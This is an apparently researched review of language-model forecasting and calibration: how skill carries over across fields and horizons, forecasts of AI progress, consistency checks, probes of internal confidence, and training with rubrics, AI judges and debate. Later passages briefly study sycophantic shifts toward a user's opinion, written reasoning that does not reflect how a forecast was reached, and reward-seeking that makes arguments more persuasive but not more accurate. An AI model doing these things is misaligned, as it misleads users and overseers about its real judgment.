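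*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less favourable result from estimating a model's chance of being right from its internal activations. Estimators trained on one dataset worked on others that called for similar reasoning, but gave inconsistent results when moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Training on varied tasks may help judgment carry over. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested separate programs that estimate whether an AI agent has completed its task. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, programs trained only on knowledge tasks or only on reasoning tasks had calibration errors of about 0.26. A program trained on a broad mix of fields had the lowest error, below the 0.142 of the best program trained directly on GAIA. But such a program may not suit every model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that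 a confidence estimator built for one model also gave better estimates than the stated confidence of models trained with DCPO, but worked less consistently on models after many steps of RLCR.

Accuracy seems to carry over less well than calibration. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's accuracy in mathematics by 1.7 percentage points and lowered it in other fields by 0.3, and the gap widened with more training. A plausible explanation is that learning to be less sure improves calibration in any field where a model is overconfident, whereas separating likely events from unlikely ones takes knowledge of the field. Training on football results might therefore make a model less overconfident about pension reform without adding to its knowledge of pensions.

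### From short horizons to long ones

Developers can collect thousands of questions that resolve within months but very few that take 20 years, so they also need judgment learned on short horizons to carry over to longer ones. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained on stock forecasts with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. The trained model did better on short horizons (56.4 against 48.9) but worse on long ones (52.3 against 57.4). The two models differ in other ways, so training may still have improved the trained model's long-range forecasts. But a developer who tested only short horizons would have picked the worse model for long ones.

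Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a more serious reversal. They studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as epidemics and house-price bubbles. They asked roughly 30 language models to give their forecasts as a range of numbers, then compared forecast quality with the models' general ability. In the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models made better short-range forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest range, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation also reversed for measles records from American states before the vaccine, from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

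The more capable models projected the growth further, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth stopped. In one test on Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this kind of error. Suppose an epidemic with 1,000 new cases a day falls to 200, after one forecaster was sure of 2,000 and another was sure of 50,000. On the question of whether cases will exceed 1,000, both get the worst possible Brier score. Merrill and colleagues instead used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

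$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual result. For a forecaster who is sure of one number, the score is the distance between that number and the result, so the penalties are 1,800 and 49,800. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, more capable models tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.45.

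The reversal seems to occur only when growth is explosive and may end suddenly. More capable models did better on artificial series that grew steadily before a similar crash, and there was no reversal on influenza data. But debts, epidemics and asset prices, all of which governments ask for advice about, can grow explosively.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting AI progress tests whether forecasters' skill survives a change in conditions. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that on 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the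 equations that describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

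The 5% forecast was close to what the sensible habit of starting from the base rate would have suggested. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4% a year. But that rate came from a time when AI could not do such work, so it was a poor guide.

A single miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Someone who makes 50 unrelated forecasts of 5% has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen, and people will remember that miss. A forecaster whose "5%" events happen 25% of the time is five times as likely as a calibrated one to miss on a given forecast, so a miss is a reason for suspicion, but it needs support from other forecasts.

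Todd (2026) provides some of that support in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054.

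Other groups did better, at least on technical questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
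| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They did well on most of the technical tests and badly on revenue and public opinion. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar split in Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts mostly came true, unlike most of its political ones. Skill in forecasting AI evidently doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting its effects, just as superforecasters' skill in geopolitics didn't carry over well to AI.

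Some forecasts were too fast or about right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that an older expert survey on 32 AI milestones was about right overall. The forecasts that were too slow are also related, because faster progress in AI affects test scores, revenue and mathematics together, so a dozen such misses may come from only a few separate mistakes.

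The wording of a question can also matter. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 people gave a median forecast of December 2035. But the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's work with Claude might not count.

Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the fast recent trend in AI and the slower earlier one, but the fast trend continued. The language models in the epidemic tests made the opposite mistake, predicting that fast growth would continue when it was about to stop. A general rule about whether to trust a trend would have failed in one of these cases. A forecaster needs to know what drives the growth and what could end it, and that knowledge is specific to each field.

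### Consistency and opposite opinions

Some tests don't require an outcome, because probabilities must follow certain rules whatever happens. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and a special case can't be more likely than the general one. Researchers can check whether a model follows these rules on questions about 2050, or on questions that will never resolve.

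If a model gives a 60% chance that a reform will survive and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one figure must be wrong by 10 points or more. Changing both to 50% improves the total Brier score for the two forecasts from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not the reform survives. But the gain is small, and the new forecasts still contain no information about the reform.

Consistency checks can also show that a model has learned how questions tend to resolve. The model that gave the reform's survival and its repeal a 35% chance each would fail such a check, because the two add up to only 70%. The eight-billion-parameter forecaster may have picked up a similar habit. After training on news questions, it became more consistent overall on questions about events as late as 2028, but less consistent between an event and its opposite.

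Another test is to ask a model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions. Suppose the model gives a reform a 70% chance of raising employment when the user supports it and 45% when the user opposes it. Some of this 25-point shift may be justified, because users sometimes know things the model doesn't. If their opinions on such questions are right 60% of the time, a model that would otherwise say 50% should say 60% to a supporter and 40% to an opponent. Testers can remove this justification by telling the model that a coin toss decided which opinion the user would express. Any remaining shift is sycophancy, or at least a failure to ignore irrelevant information.

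The forecast of 5% for a Millennium problem could pass both tests. A forecaster could give a 5% chance that at least one of the problems will be solved, 1% that the Riemann hypothesis will be, and 95% that none will be, and give the same figures to AI enthusiasts and sceptics. These forecasts would be consistent and wouldn't depend on the listener, but the 5% would still be far too low. A model that answered 50% to every simple yes-or-no question would also pass the opposite-opinion test and the check on opposites.

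### Stated and internal estimates

Another test compares a model's stated confidence with an estimate that small classifiers, called probes, compute from its internal activations. In their July 2026 study, Sarfati and colleagues ran this test on an eight-billion-parameter news forecaster, using the best-calibrated type of probe and 3,020 forecasts covering 302 new questions.

When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right 44% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. But the two were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. So the probe mostly corrected for the model's overconfidence, and simply rescaling the stated confidence might have worked about as well.

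The evidence for extra internal information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general model that the researchers did not train. A probe reduced its calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102. The probe also raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783, which rescaling alone could not have done.

A probe could show that a model's stated confidence is 80% when its activations point to 55%, but not that both figures are wrong because something was missing from the training data. Training each probe also required thousands of resolved forecasts, so using one on an unresolvable question again depends on learning carrying over from resolved questions. On questions from Al Jazeera, which differed in theme and format from the probe's training questions, the forecasting model's probe had a calibration error of 0.140. This was lower than the 0.178 for the model's stated confidence, but about three times the probe's error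 on questions like those it was trained on.

### Rubrics, AI judges and debate

These tests can find faults, but they don't identify the right forecast. To train a model on questions without outcomes, developers need something else to reward. They could grade its reasoning with a rubric, ask another AI to judge it, or have two models debate. These methods can teach the model something about the world only if they add information it doesn't already have.

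A rubric might give points for using a base rate, considering contrary evidence and averaging several estimates. Its value depends on where those criteria came from. Researchers in the IARPA tournament tested their training course against real outcomes, so a rubric based on that course would include some of what they learned from those outcomes. If the criteria came only from what a profession considers good practice, the rubric would reward what the profession approves of, without evidence that it improves accuracy. Murphy and Saenz could reward a medical model for useful questions because their simulator contained the patient's true condition, but nobody has such a simulator for a currency union. Even a well-tested rubric might have given full marks to a forecaster who worked out the 4% base rate for Millennium problems, considered recent progress and settled on 5%, whether or not 5% was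 a good estimate.

A model's written reasoning may also not be what produced its forecast. Xu and colleagues point out that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome when the forecast is made. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a model's prompt one at a time. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five points in 460 cases, but in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. When they made a larger model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer 67% of the time, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points. Rewarding better-looking reasoning could therefore change what a model writes without improving its forecasts much.

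An AI judge can apply a rubric to far more answers than people can, but a model trained on the judge's grades will also learn the judge's mistakes. A model trained on simulated hindsight would likewise learn the simulator's mistakes. Market prices can be wrong too, but traders lose money on bad estimates, which gives them a reason to look for better information.

The judge can add information if it looks things up. A model might support its forecast by claiming that five of seven similar reforms raised employment. A judge with access to the records can check this, and the reward can then teach the model to get such facts right. The judge still can't check whether those seven reforms are a good guide to the one being forecast.

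Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. If one model describes five successful reforms, its opponent has a reason to mention two that failed, so the judge may learn something a single adviser would have left out. But the debaters are rewarded for winning, and Wen and colleagues showed that training a model to win approval can make its arguments more convincing without making its answers more accurate. If both debaters learned from the same optimistic articles about the reforms, neither may know what those articles left out.

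A debate in the summer of 2026 about the Millennium problems could have brought out the main evidence on both sides. One debater could have pointed out that AI's score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% to 41% in about a year, and the other that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 26 years. The judge would still have had to decide how much weight to give each fact, and neither debater could have shown whether the judge had done so correctly.
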